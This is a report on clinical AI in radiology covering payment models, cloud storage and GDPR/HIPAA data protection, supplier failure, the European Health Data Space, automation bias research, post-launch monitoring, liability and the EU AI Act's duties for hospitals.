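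The main objection to the fee is that it is unfair, because two women could have the same scan on the same machine and only the one who could afford the fee would get the extra check. There is a strong case for offering the AI to everyone if it finds more cancers without causing much harm, and otherwise it is hard to justify selling it to anyone. The Dutch participants similarly objected that private whole-body scans could turn differences in income into differences in health.

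A small fee is easier to defend as a temporary arrangement, especially if the centre waives it for women who can't pay. But the results from women who pay would be hard to interpret. Women with a family history of breast cancer may be more willing to pay, so a clinic could find more cancers in the paying group even if the software made no difference.

Sweden has less need for such a charge because AI can replace many of the second readings there, and a screening programme could pay for the software at least partly with the savings. American screening usually has no second reading to replace, so AI is an added expense.

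### Should insurers pay separately for AI?

Payers have not settled whether to pay for AI in radiology, the question Lobig and colleagues raise in the title of their 2023 paper, *To pay or not to pay for artificial intelligence applications in radiology*. The case for separate payment is that hospitals will otherwise neglect tools that mainly benefit patients or other parts of the health system. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told Hall that the add-on payment would give patients earlier access to AI and make it easier for hospitals to invest. Aidoc benefits directly from the payment, but the argument is reasonable, because a hospital that receives a fixed payment per stay may be unable to afford a tool that prevents a costly illness five years later.

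The argument against paying for each use is that it rewards hospitals for using the software, whether or not it helps patients. At €2 a scan, an insurer would pay €80,000 for 40,000 scans even if no patient was diagnosed sooner.

In the 2000s, Medicare paid extra for an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and the software became routine in American screening. Lehman and colleagues later found that it did not make radiologists more accurate (*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, 2015). Clinics can therefore adopt a tool widely because insurers pay for it, even when it doesn't help. This history is not a good guide to how well current tools work, because the MASAI results suggest that newer AI is much better.

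If insurers refuse to pay separately for an AI tool, a hospital has to make a business case for buying it. This works well for tools that save the hospital money. If report-drafting software makes radiologists faster, the hospital can fund it through savings on staff time or outside reading fees, and an extra insurer payment would mostly increase the hospital's or the vendor's income. The approach works badly for tools that mainly prevent illness, because the hospital that buys them may never receive the savings.

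Who should pay therefore depends on who benefits. At Vestre Viken, much of the benefit stayed within the trust, so managers could have moved money between departments without involving an insurer. An insurer or national fund is better suited to pay for a tool that finds cancer earlier, provided there is good evidence that patients benefit. Aidoc's triage tool might fit either description. The hospital already gains under Medicare's fixed payment if faster triage shortens hospital stays, but the argument for the add-on payment is stronger if faster triage mainly prevents later complications.

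A temporary payment could let hospitals use a promising tool while researchers study it. NICE took a similar approach with its two-year approval of four fracture tools. For this to work, the payer has to decide in advance which results would justify continuing, and be willing to stop paying if they don't appear. Stopping may be difficult once hospitals have reorganised their work around the software and come to rely on the income.

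## Where are the images and AI results stored?

The original images normally stay in the hospital's PACS, but many AI tools analyse a copy in a cloud data centre that another company runs. How long that copy is kept depends mainly on the contract. The copies usually aren't anonymous, because the hospital has to match each AI result to the right patient, though hospital staff often call them anonymous. The results take up little space, so storing them is easier than deciding whether they belong in the patient's permanent record.

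### Two routes out of the hospital

At the Norwegian trust Vestre Viken, the fracture tool BoneView analyses X-rays in a cloud service in Belgium, according to Severinsen and colleagues. After each image leaves PACS, software removes the patient's identity before the analysis and restores it when the result returns to PACS. Staff then see a traffic-light colour in the RIS.

The trust considered European hosting essential, along with compliance with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that Norway also applies. It included lawyers in the project group partly to deal with cloud storage. Gleamer makes BoneView, and the trust runs it on a platform from Philips and Blackford.

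The Swedish department's tool, AI-Doc, handles data similarly. A radiologist told Nilsen and colleagues that a local server anonymises the data and sends it to the cloud, "and then it bounces back". This is one doctor's summary, so it is weaker evidence of the technical details than the Norwegian description.

Neither study reports what remains in the cloud afterwards. In a system of this kind, each stop can keep several things.

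| Stop | What can remain there |
|---|---|
| PACS | Original images, marked-up copies, backups |
| RIS | AI result, radiologist's report, log of who opened the case |
| Software that removes names | Key linking codes to patients, temporary copies, transfer logs |
| Vendor's cloud | Copies of images, results, error logs, backups |

Copies of an image can remain even if nobody planned to keep them. If a vendor deletes each image after a day but keeps its nightly backups for 30 days, the image lasts about a month. An engineer may also save an image to find out why its analysis failed.

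### Why "anonymised" is usually the wrong word

An AI result can return to the right patient only if somebody holds a key that links the two, so the images are pseudonymised, although staff and researchers in both countries describe them as anonymised. Under the GDPR, pseudonymised images are still personal data for the hospital. Destroying the key would not change this while the originals are in PACS, because the hospital could identify patients by comparing the images with the originals.

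The vendor's position is less clear, since the vendor normally has no key. The EU Court of Justice addressed a similar situation in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank, and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form.

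The court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because a recipient may have no way to identify the people concerned. But the SRB still had to tell those people about the transfer, because it could identify them when it collected their comments. By the same reasoning, a hospital can't leave an AI vendor out of its privacy notice just because the vendor receives only pseudonymised data.

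Vendors probably gain little from the first part of the ruling. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, published its draft interpretation, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), in July. If a company handles data on someone else's behalf, the board would judge from that other party's perspective whether the data are personal. Images that a vendor analyses for a hospital would therefore be personal data for the vendor too. According to the board, the same kind of data could be anonymous for an independent institute that receives excerpts from patient records and decides for itself how to use them.

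This interpretation isn't settled. The legal blog Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) points out that the court did not consider the role of a company working on another's behalf. Deloitte was working for the SRB, so a vendor could argue that the ruling also covers its situation. The consultation on the draft closed only on 30 October, and SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, notes that EU lawmakers were also discussing changes to the GDPR that involve the definition of personal data. In the meantime, a hospital is safer if it treats the vendor's copies as personal data.

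### How a scan can identify someone

Medical image files usually contain a header with the patient's name, date of birth and examination time, and some images also have text burned into the picture. Software used to remove the patient's name can strip the header and still miss the burned-in text.

The anatomy in a scan can also identify a patient. In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) reconstructed faces from the head scans of 84 volunteers and compared them with photographs. The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 of them, or 83%. Finding one person among millions would be much harder, but someone who already suspects whose scan it is needs to check only a few photographs.

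Software may be able to recognise a patient from an X-ray, even though the image shows no face. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a program to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it was right for about 96% of pairs (*Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature of medical chest X-ray data*). This doesn't reveal a name by itself, but it could link an unnamed X-ray to a named one.

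The EDPB draft has three tests for anonymous data. Nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or infer more about them from it. Data that fails a test needs further analysis before it can be called anonymous. The board expects re-identification to work best on detailed records of individuals, and a CT scan is such a record. A vendor's contractual promise not to identify anyone helps, but McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that it should only supplement technical protection.

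### Who answers for the data, and what the contract must settle

Under the GDPR, the hospital is normally the controller, because it decides why and how to use patients' data. The vendor is a processor, which means it may use the data only on the hospital's instructions. Processors also have some duties, such as keeping the data secure and telling the controller about a breach, but the hospital remains responsible for the data when it outsources the analysis.

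The law requires a written contract between the two. For an AI tool, it should answer at least these questions:

- Where does the vendor process the images, and from which countries can its engineers open them? A Belgian data centre offers less protection if support staff on another continent can log in.
- When does the vendor delete images, results, logs and backups?
- May the vendor use the images to train or test its products?
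- Which subcontractors does the vendor use, and how can the hospital object to a new one?
- What happens to the data if another company buys the vendor, or the vendor fails?

The deletion date greatly affects how much data a leak could expose. Suppose a hospital sends 40,000 examinations a year to the cloud. A vendor that deletes each one after 30 days holds about 3,300 at any time, while one that keeps them all until a three-year contract ends will hold 120,000 by then. The GDPR requires the vendor, as processor, to delete or return personal data at the end of the service unless another law obliges it to keep them, but the hospital can insist on an earlier date.

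Training is the most contentious of these questions, because the vendor has something to gain. BoneView doesn't learn from the images it analyses, and Severinsen and colleagues note that extensive changes to it would need a new CE mark. Gleamer therefore doesn't need to keep Vestre Viken's X-rays to provide the service, although they could be useful for developing the next version of BoneView. Future patients might also benefit, since the tool has trouble with images of children and older adults. But a vendor that uses images for its own products is choosing the purpose itself, so it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal grounds. A hospital that agrees to this should do so in a separate clause that limits which images the vendor may use and for how long.

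The US health privacy law, HIPAA, has similar roles. The hospital is a "covered entity" and the vendor a "business associate", and they also need a contract. The biggest difference is in the rules for data without names. A US hospital can treat data as de-identified if it removes 18 listed types of identifier, including full-face photographs and comparable images, or if an expert finds that the risk of identification is very small. It may keep a code for re-linking the data if the code isn't based on information about the patient and the hospital doesn't reveal how the re-linking works. With a route like Vestre Viken's, the images could therefore fall outside HIPAA, but under the GDPR they remain the hospital's personal data.

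Vendors can also reuse images more easily in the United States. If the contract allows a vendor to de-identify images for its own purposes, HIPAA doesn't restrict what the vendor then does with them, although state laws or the contract may. HIPAA also doesn't require storage in the United States, whereas the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe. Hospitals have up to 60 days to notify patients of a breach under HIPAA, while a controller normally has 72 hours to notify the regulator under the GDPR.

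### Should AI results stay in the patient's record?

The strongest clinical reason to keep an AI result is that somebody acted on it. At Vestre Viken, for example, many patients go home before a radiologist reads the X-ray. If the hospital keeps only the radiologist's report, the record won't show why the patient left. Old measurements are also useful for comparing with later scans.

The legal reason is similar. If a patient sues over a missed fracture, the hospital will want to show what the staff saw when they made the decision. It can't rely on running the image through the tool again, because the vendor may have changed the software or gone out of business.

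One argument against keeping everything permanently is that every later reader would have to scroll past surplus images like those that puzzled radiologists in Brisbane.

Hospitals also worry that a lawyer could present a dismissed AI flag as an ignored warning. Results from LungIMPACT, the trial of chest X-ray prioritisation, suggest that a hospital that stored every AI result could build up thousands of disagreements a year between the software and the radiologists. Most would be harmless, but a lawyer could obtain any of them.

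Deleting the results is a poor defence against this, because a copy may survive in the vendor's logs and the hospital would then have to explain why it deleted its own. A short note from the radiologist saying why the flag was wrong protects the hospital better, but requiring one for every harmless flag would add to the extra work that radiologists already complain about.

Professional guidance tends to favour keeping the AI results. The Royal College of Radiologists' draft workflow sends them to PACS and the RIS, which hospitals use for long-term records. Because UK law requires a person to evaluate every X-ray and CT scan, the hospital needs to label the AI result clearly as coming from the software.

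A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short text entry permanently, with the finding, the software version, the time and whether the reader agreed. The hospital could hide the marked-up images from the normal view, or delete them after a fixed period if nobody had relied on them. The EU AI Act's rules on logs are a separate matter, because a technical log doesn't have to be part of the patient's record.

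### How much space do the results need?

For 40,000 examinations a year, a tool that returns 25 MB of extra images per examination adds 1 TB of data a year. A tool that returns a full second copy of each examination, at 500 MB, adds 20 TB a year. The table is based on the assumptions that the hospital deletes nothing for ten years and pays €20 per terabyte per month, which is an invented price.

| | 25 MB of extra images | 500 MB full copy |
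|---|---|---|
| Added each year | 1 TB | 20 TB |
| Stored after ten years | 10 TB | 200 TB |
| Yearly bill for that amount | €2,400 | €48,000 |

A second copy for backup would double these figures. Even then, storing the smaller output would cost little compared with a licence of, say, €80,000 a year, so cost is a weak reason to delete it. Full copies cost more to store, but they contain mostly pixels that PACS already has. A hospital can avoid much of this expense by asking the vendor to send only the marks, which the viewing software then draws over the original. Text entries of 10 KB each would total only 0.4 GB a year.

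### Cloud or on-site storage?

A hospital can decide separately where to store its images and where to analyse them. It can keep its archive on site and still send copies to the cloud for analysis. It can also run some AI tools on its own servers, so that no image has to leave the building.

Cloud storage is usually cheaper at first, because the hospital pays only for the space it uses. If an on-site system costs €60,000, lasts five years and needs €15,000 a year for staff time and electricity, it works out at €27,000 a year, the same as storing about 113 TB in the cloud at the price above. A hospital that stored full copies would exceed 113 TB in its sixth year, while one that stored only the smaller output would hold 10 TB after ten years.

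On-site storage is not automatically more secure. In ProPublica's *Millions of Americans' Medical Images and Data Are Available on the Internet*, Gillum, Kao and Larson (2019) identified 187 American servers that held medical images or patient data without passwords or basic protection. The records belonged to more than 5 million US patients. Anyone who knew where to look could have opened some of the records with free software.

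At Northeast Radiology, a practice in New York and Connecticut, unauthorised people had access to the PACS server between April 2019 and January 2020. The practice notified 298,532 patients, and in 2025 it agreed to pay the US government $350,000. Both cases involved ordinary image archives, not AI tools, which is a reason to check the hospital's own PACS as carefully as the vendor's cloud.

A large cloud provider can usually afford more security specialists than a hospital, but it also holds many customers' data, so one mistake can affect many patients. Each AI tool that receives copies of images adds another place they can leak from, however secure the main archive is.

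The main disadvantage of the cloud is that the hospital depends on its internet connection and its provider. If the connection fails, a hospital with an on-site archive loses its cloud-based AI but can still read scans, while a hospital with everything in the cloud could also lose access to old images. Moving 200 TB out of a provider's cloud would take nearly 19 days of continuous transfer at one gigabit per second, and some providers charge for the transfer. A hospital that runs an AI tool on-site still depends on the vendor for licences and updates.

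### When the supplier fails

The evaluators of England's AI Diagnostic Fund told the Nuffield Trust that one trust lost its AI tool when the supplier went bankrupt, but they didn't name the supplier or explain what happened to the data.

The failure of Behold.ai, a British company that supplied lung cancer software to several NHS organisations, is better documented. It went into administration in January 2025 after winning no contracts from the Fund, according to Digital Health News' *Digital health startup Behold.ai enters administration* (2025). Because it had no Fund contracts, it may not be the supplier the evaluators meant. Hemel Hempstead Hospital had deployed Behold.ai's chest X-ray tool only 16 months earlier and connected it to both PACS and the RIS, according to a register entry from the Royal College of Radiologists (2023).

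Behold.ai's chief executive, Simon Rasalingham, complained that the Fund had paid overseas competitors and called this a national security risk to "our data". He had just lost those contracts. The company's collapse shows that a domestic supplier can also leave hospitals without a service.

Behold.ai later went into liquidation. Gordon Brothers' *RedDot AI platform*, the sale listing for its assets, includes the software, intellectual property, regulatory documents, technical manuals and trade marks, but doesn't mention patient data. If Behold.ai was only a data processor, it had no right to sell the hospitals' images. But a buyer would still get software trained on patients' scans, and hospitals generally can't remove the effect of those scans from a trained model.

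If an AI vendor becomes insolvent, the hospital should still have its original images, because the vendor worked on copies, but it could lose any AI results stored only in the vendor's system. The copies are a bigger worry because, although the vendor must still delete them, the engineers who know where the backups are may have left. Frequent deletion during the contract is therefore much safer than a promise to delete everything at the end. It also helps if only the hospital holds the key that links codes to patients.

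The department also needs a plan for working without the tool. At Vestre Viken, patients with no visible fracture would probably have to wait for a radiologist again. A contract can require notice before a planned shutdown, but a bankrupt company may stop paying its cloud provider before it can give notice.

### What the European Health Data Space will require

The European Health Data Space is a 2025 EU regulation that gives patients and clinicians easier access to digital health records and opens those records to research. The European Commission's health department (DG SANTE) explains the timetable in its non-binding *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026).

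| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to define the common exchange format |
| 26 March 2029 | Hospitals must make most types of data available for research |
| 26 March 2031 | Patients and clinicians get access to scans and imaging reports |

From 2031, patients will be able to view and download their scans for free, and clinicians treating them in another EU country will be able to request the scans. This includes older scans if they are already digital, but hospitals don't have to digitise old film. Hospitals will need to send and receive images in the common format, but they can keep their existing systems if they have software that converts the files. The EU regulation also bans hospitals from charging patients or other healthcare providers for sharing the data.

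Patients will be able to hide scans from other clinicians and, except in an emergency, those clinicians won't see that anything is missing. So a radiologist who finds no earlier scan through the new service can't assume that none was taken. Patients will also be able to see who has used the service to open their data.

This makes the decision about storing AI results more important. DG SANTE says patients' right to share their data covers conclusions about them as well as the images. An AI finding stored with the scan or report might therefore reach the patient and the next hospital. If so, an unexplained false positive could cause worry or an unnecessary extra scan.

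Hospitals can exchange images without copying them all into a central archive. *EURIDICE* (van den Heuvel and Kammerer, 2026) describes a proposed European standard in which hospitals share a small file with links to the images in PACS. This would save storage, but PACS would have to answer outside requests reliably, and a hospital whose cloud provider charges for downloads could face higher bills.

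The research rules start earlier. The Commission's list of data types due in 2029 doesn't include images as a separate item, but they probably count as part of patients' health records or as data from medical devices, which are both on the list. The hospital will have to describe its data sets to a national body, review the descriptions at least once a year and supply data when that body grants a permit. As controller, the hospital has these duties even if a company stores the images for it.

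Companies can apply for permits too, because the regulation counts training AI for healthcare as research. They would work with the data in a secure environment. Patients can opt out, but opting out affects only permits approved afterwards. AI vendors will therefore have another legal way to get images for training, which weakens their case for broad reuse rights in contracts that hospitals sign now.

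The regulation doesn't apply to England's NHS. In the EU, a five-year PACS contract signed at the end of 2026 would still be running at the 2031 deadline, so hospitals buying a system now should settle who will pay for the new format.

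## How do these concerns affect safety and accountability?

Automation bias is the best-documented of these dangers. In experiments, readers often follow a wrong AI result even when they would have been right without it. There is much less evidence that staff's other concerns lead to patient harm. Many hospitals monitor their AI tools poorly, and staff disagree about who is responsible for errors, but there is little direct evidence that either problem has injured patients.

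| Possible link | What studies have shown | What is only plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure makes staff trust AI too much | Staff follow wrong results, and pathologists lean on AI more when rushed | The same effect of time pressure in imaging departments |
| Nobody funds monitoring, so falling accuracy goes unnoticed | Many hospitals monitor poorly | An unnoticed fall that harmed patients |
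| Tasks move without training or authority, so responsibility is unclear | Staff disagree about who is responsible | Harm to patients as a result |
| Missing records prevent anyone from reconstructing an error | Nothing directly | The whole link |

### Following a wrong AI result

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography experiment with the largest effects, by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. These results probably overstate the danger in practice, because few radiologists would keep trusting a tool that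 was wrong 30% of the time.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, tested a real product that looks for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). Nine radiologists read 20 scans with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The software raised a false alarm on half of the scans. The three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm at the falsely flagged spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI, compared with 9 without. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

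The same software raised the group's sensitivity from 88% to 97% and cut the average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. But the readers had to look at the AI's marks first, which may have strengthened the bias. The researchers also chose the scans to test false alarms, so the study is little help in predicting what happens when the software misses something.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) report the most relevant test of radiographers in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*. They asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students whether X-rays of the hand and arm showed an abnormality. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 exams in the study.

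| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographers, AI correct | 51% | 65% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 69% | 64% |
| Students, AI correct | 44% | 57% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59% | 49% |

The percentages show how often participants gave the right answer. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind in 33% of cases, compared with 19% for radiographers. Each person saw only three exams, often on a phone, so the falls in accuracy could be due to chance. The data also date from 2021.

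Clinicians can disagree with an AI's interpretation of an image and still let it change how they manage the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a breast imaging simulation with trainee radiologists. When the trainees classified a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the AI 19.4% of the time. Similarly, a radiographer could suspect a fracture but send the patient home because the software didn't detect one.

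Warning clinicians that an AI system is unreliable may not stop them from relying on it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, cites research in which clinicians followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after such a warning.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which 227 radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) cites an experiment with 140 radiologists in which some did worse with AI, and years of experience did not predict which ones. A hospital therefore can't assume that only its junior staff need training in when to overrule a tool.

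### Does time pressure make it worse?

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested this directly, but with pathologists, who examine tissue samples. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with AI. They did half of each round under time pressure.

In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone switched to the AI's wrong answer. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold that matters for genetic testing. Time pressure did not make these switches more common, but rushed experts gave the AI more weight and made larger errors after switching. AI still improved the experts' overall accuracy and offset some of the harm from time pressure.

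This only partly supports the fear that busy staff will trust AI too much. A pathologist's estimate can be slightly or badly wrong, but a radiographer usually has to decide whether there is a fracture, so the larger errors have no obvious equivalent in radiography. Rosbach and colleagues also note that studies in other fields have had conflicting results on whether people rely on automation more or less when time is short. An imaging department could reasonably expect more automation bias on its busiest shifts, but nobody can yet say how much more.

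### Who checks the tool after launch?

The people who check AI tools often do it without pay or protected time. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025, half in the US and half in the UK. They included eight radiologists and eight medical physicists or similar specialists. Fifteen helped govern AI in their hospital, a professional society or both.

Some hospitals relied on medical students and trainee doctors to monitor AI tools, and some British interviewees had applied for short-term grants to fund this work. One US radiologist realised that the department had five tools and was "not really tracking quality for any of these". A British specialist said that getting a tool approved took so much work that monitoring became "an afterthought". Another thought there was little point in planning monitoring until people agreed whose job it was.

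Hospitals with more resources were better at vetting AI tools. Some had committees with the expertise to test a tool before release and require several rounds of approval. But a US radiologist outside the academic centres said the hospital trusted vendors to report how well their own products worked. All but one of the US hospital staff interviewed came from academic centres, so ordinary American hospitals may well have less capacity for vetting than these interviews suggest. Beger and colleagues also conclude that most radiology departments lack the staff and infrastructure to monitor their tools properly. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment, and this conclusion doesn't obviously serve the company.

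An AI tool's accuracy can fall when a hospital buys a new scanner, its mix of patients changes or the vendor updates the software. Detecting the fall takes a fairly large sample. If a fracture tool's sensitivity drops from 95% to 90%, the expected number of misses in 50 fractures rises from 2.5 to 5, but an unchanged tool would also miss five or more about one time in ten. In 400 fractures, the expected number rises from 20 to 40, and an unchanged tool would be very unlikely to miss 40 or more.

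At Bærum, the Norwegian hospital where researchers checked a month of results, 1,052 exams would provide a sample of about that size. Radiologists there read every X-ray anyway, so their readings already provide the correct answers, and the main cost is comparing the AI's results with them. Monitoring is therefore much cheaper in a hospital where radiologists still read every X-ray than in one that has to arrange extra readings.

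Some of Ganesh's interviewees wanted a central body, such as the NHS, to monitor the AI. It could combine results from many hospitals and detect a faulty update sooner. But it might miss a problem that affects only one hospital's scanner, so someone at each hospital would still have to check its results.

### What UK and US rules leave to the hospital

According to Ganesh and colleagues, the FDA and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency have begun developing guidance on reporting how devices perform after they go on sale, but have limited oversight of how hospitals use AI.

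Since June 2025, manufacturers that sell medical devices in Great Britain have had stricter duties to collect data on devices in use and report serious incidents. American hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. These rules are better suited to obvious failures than to gradual ones. If an AI tool misses a fracture but a radiologist finds it the next day and the patient recovers, the hospital may have nothing serious enough to report. Yet a rise in such misses could be the first sign that the tool has become less accurate.

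Professional bodies fill some of this gap with advice. In 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe and Australasia published joint guidance on buying, using and monitoring AI tools. The American College of Radiology also runs a registry where hospitals can compare their AI results, but taking part is voluntary. Several of Ganesh's interviewees complained that too many organisations were issuing overlapping guidance. They wanted instructions they could put into practice, which is understandable because people read the guidance in their spare time.

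### One missed fracture

Suppose a patient comes to a hospital that uses AI the way Vestre Viken does. The software finds no fracture in an injured finger, the radiographer agrees, and the patient goes home. The next morning, a radiologist sees a fracture, and the hospital calls the patient back for treatment.

Most errors of this kind probably do little harm. At Bærum, for example, only one of the software's misses may have delayed treatment. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a patient seeking compensation from a radiologist generally has to show harm, fault and a causal link between them. If a finger heals just as well after a day's delay, the claim will probably fail, even if somebody made a mistake.

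If there was harm, several parties may have to answer for different parts of it.

| | If a radiologist reads the X-ray next day | If nobody reads it again |
|---|---|---|
| Radiographer | Checking the image and following the hospital's rules | The same, but as the last person to check |
| Radiologist | Reading the image correctly and on time | Nothing on this image, but perhaps their part in approving the routine |
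| Hospital | Training, staffing, clear rules and calling the patient back | Also the decision to drop the second reading |
| Manufacturer | Defects, misleading claims and poor instructions | The same, unless the hospital used the tool outside its approved purpose |

The hospital bears the most responsibility in both cases, because it chose the tool, designed the routine and decided how much training to provide. In England, an NHS trust normally pays compensation for its employees' negligence, although a radiographer may still have to answer to the professional regulator. In Norway, a patient can claim from a state compensation scheme without proving which member of staff was at fault.

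A radiographer who isn't trained to interpret X-rays has a reasonable defence if they followed the routine. Ganesh and colleagues warn that clinicians could end up in a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a system they barely control or understand. Their interviewees mostly held the clinician who used the tool responsible for the outcome. In a European Society of Radiology survey that Parikh and Lexa cite, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility and 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

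A single missed fracture doesn't show that an AI tool is defective, because a tool with 95% sensitivity misses one fracture in 20 even when it works as described. The manufacturer would bear more responsibility if an update had lowered the accuracy or if it had known about a weakness and not disclosed it. New EU product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly include software. Patients will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they will still generally have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage.

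Dropping the second reading would affect patient safety as well as the division of blame. At Bærum's miss rate of 2.3%, the software would make nearly 600 misses a year in a trust that X-rays 26,000 patients annually. Radiographers would catch some of them, but the hospital might learn of the others only if the patients came back in pain. It would also lose the daily comparison that shows how often the software is wrong. In the UK, a trained and authorised person would still have to evaluate each X-ray, so the hospital would have to formally give that role to the radiographer.

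To learn from the error, the hospital would need to know what the radiographer thought before seeing the AI result. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a radiographer who overlooked the fracture from one who noticed something but deferred to the software. The first may need training in reading X-rays, while the second may need training on when to overrule the AI. A rule that staff must record disagreements, like the one in Vestfold, would not help because the radiographer agreed with the AI.

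*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. If writing down a first decision took ten seconds, a radiographer with 60 X-rays a shift would spend ten minutes on it. A hospital could keep these records for one week every few months and still learn how often its staff switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI result.

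Unclear authority can also cause trouble when AI reports a problem that isn't there. One British radiologist told Ganesh and colleagues about a case in which AI reported a brain haemorrhage and a radiologist disagreed. The treating physician had seen the AI result and insisted that the radiologist call a specialist at another hospital in the middle of the night, just to confirm that there was no haemorrhage. The story is second-hand, but it shows why a hospital should decide in advance whose opinion prevails.

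### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who missed something

Radiologists who miss an abnormality may be judged more harshly if AI found it. In an experiment published in 2025, a team led by Brown University researchers gave 1,334 members of the public a short description of a lawsuit against a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed (652 participants) or a cancer (682 participants). The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports how many sided with the patient.

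| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the abnormality, the AI's error did not clearly help the radiologist's legal defence unless participants learned how rarely the tool makes that mistake. Michael Bernstein, the study's lead author, suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think AI "gets everything perfect". A hospital that monitors its tool would have local error rates to show a court, which is a practical reason to fund monitoring.

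Perceived liability also depends on when the radiologist reads the scan. In a follow-up with 282 participants, the AI correctly flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly disagreed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty if they had read the scan only after seeing the AI result, compared with 53% if they had read it both before and after, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. AJMC (2026), a US health care journal, notes that nobody knows whether a second look would also protect the radiologist when the AI misses an abnormality. Reading every scan twice would also take time that the tool was supposed to save.

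Fear of such judgements could cause automation bias. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face extra tests and anxiety. Two of the nine radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

These experiments can't predict real verdicts. Participants read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear from both sides and discuss the case. Most malpractice cases also settle before trial. In Germany, judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, so the views of ordinary people matter less.

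But doctors may judge their colleagues in a similar way. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 248 German physicians about a fictional doctor who had used AI to choose a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated the decision 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 5.31 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting it received similar ratings. The study concerned a treatment decision, so it is only indirect evidence about reading scans.

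Staff may worry less as they gain experience with AI. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* reports that liability was radiologists' main legal and ethical concern at an NHS site before a chest X-ray tool was introduced. Once it was in use, some were wary of disagreeing with it at first but soon became comfortable overriding it. But in Brisbane, Naicker and colleagues found that legal uncertainty continued to limit trust in the tool used there.

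### What the EU AI Act will require of hospitals

The AI Act treats most AI tools for interpreting scans as high-risk, because they are medical devices that an independent body has to assess. Hospitals that use them are "deployers" and will have several duties of their own:

- They must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.
- They must follow the manufacturer's instructions and monitor how the tool works. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities.
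- They must keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control.
- They must tell affected staff and their representatives before they start using the tool at work.

The Act also mentions automation bias by name. Manufacturers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it.

These duties match many of radiographers' complaints. A hospital that asked radiographers to act on AI results without training or the authority to disagree would have trouble meeting the first duty. The duty to inform staff is weaker, because a hospital can tell radiographers about a tool without asking whether they want it. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, since a patient can bring a claim years after an error. The Act doesn't provide money for any of this work.

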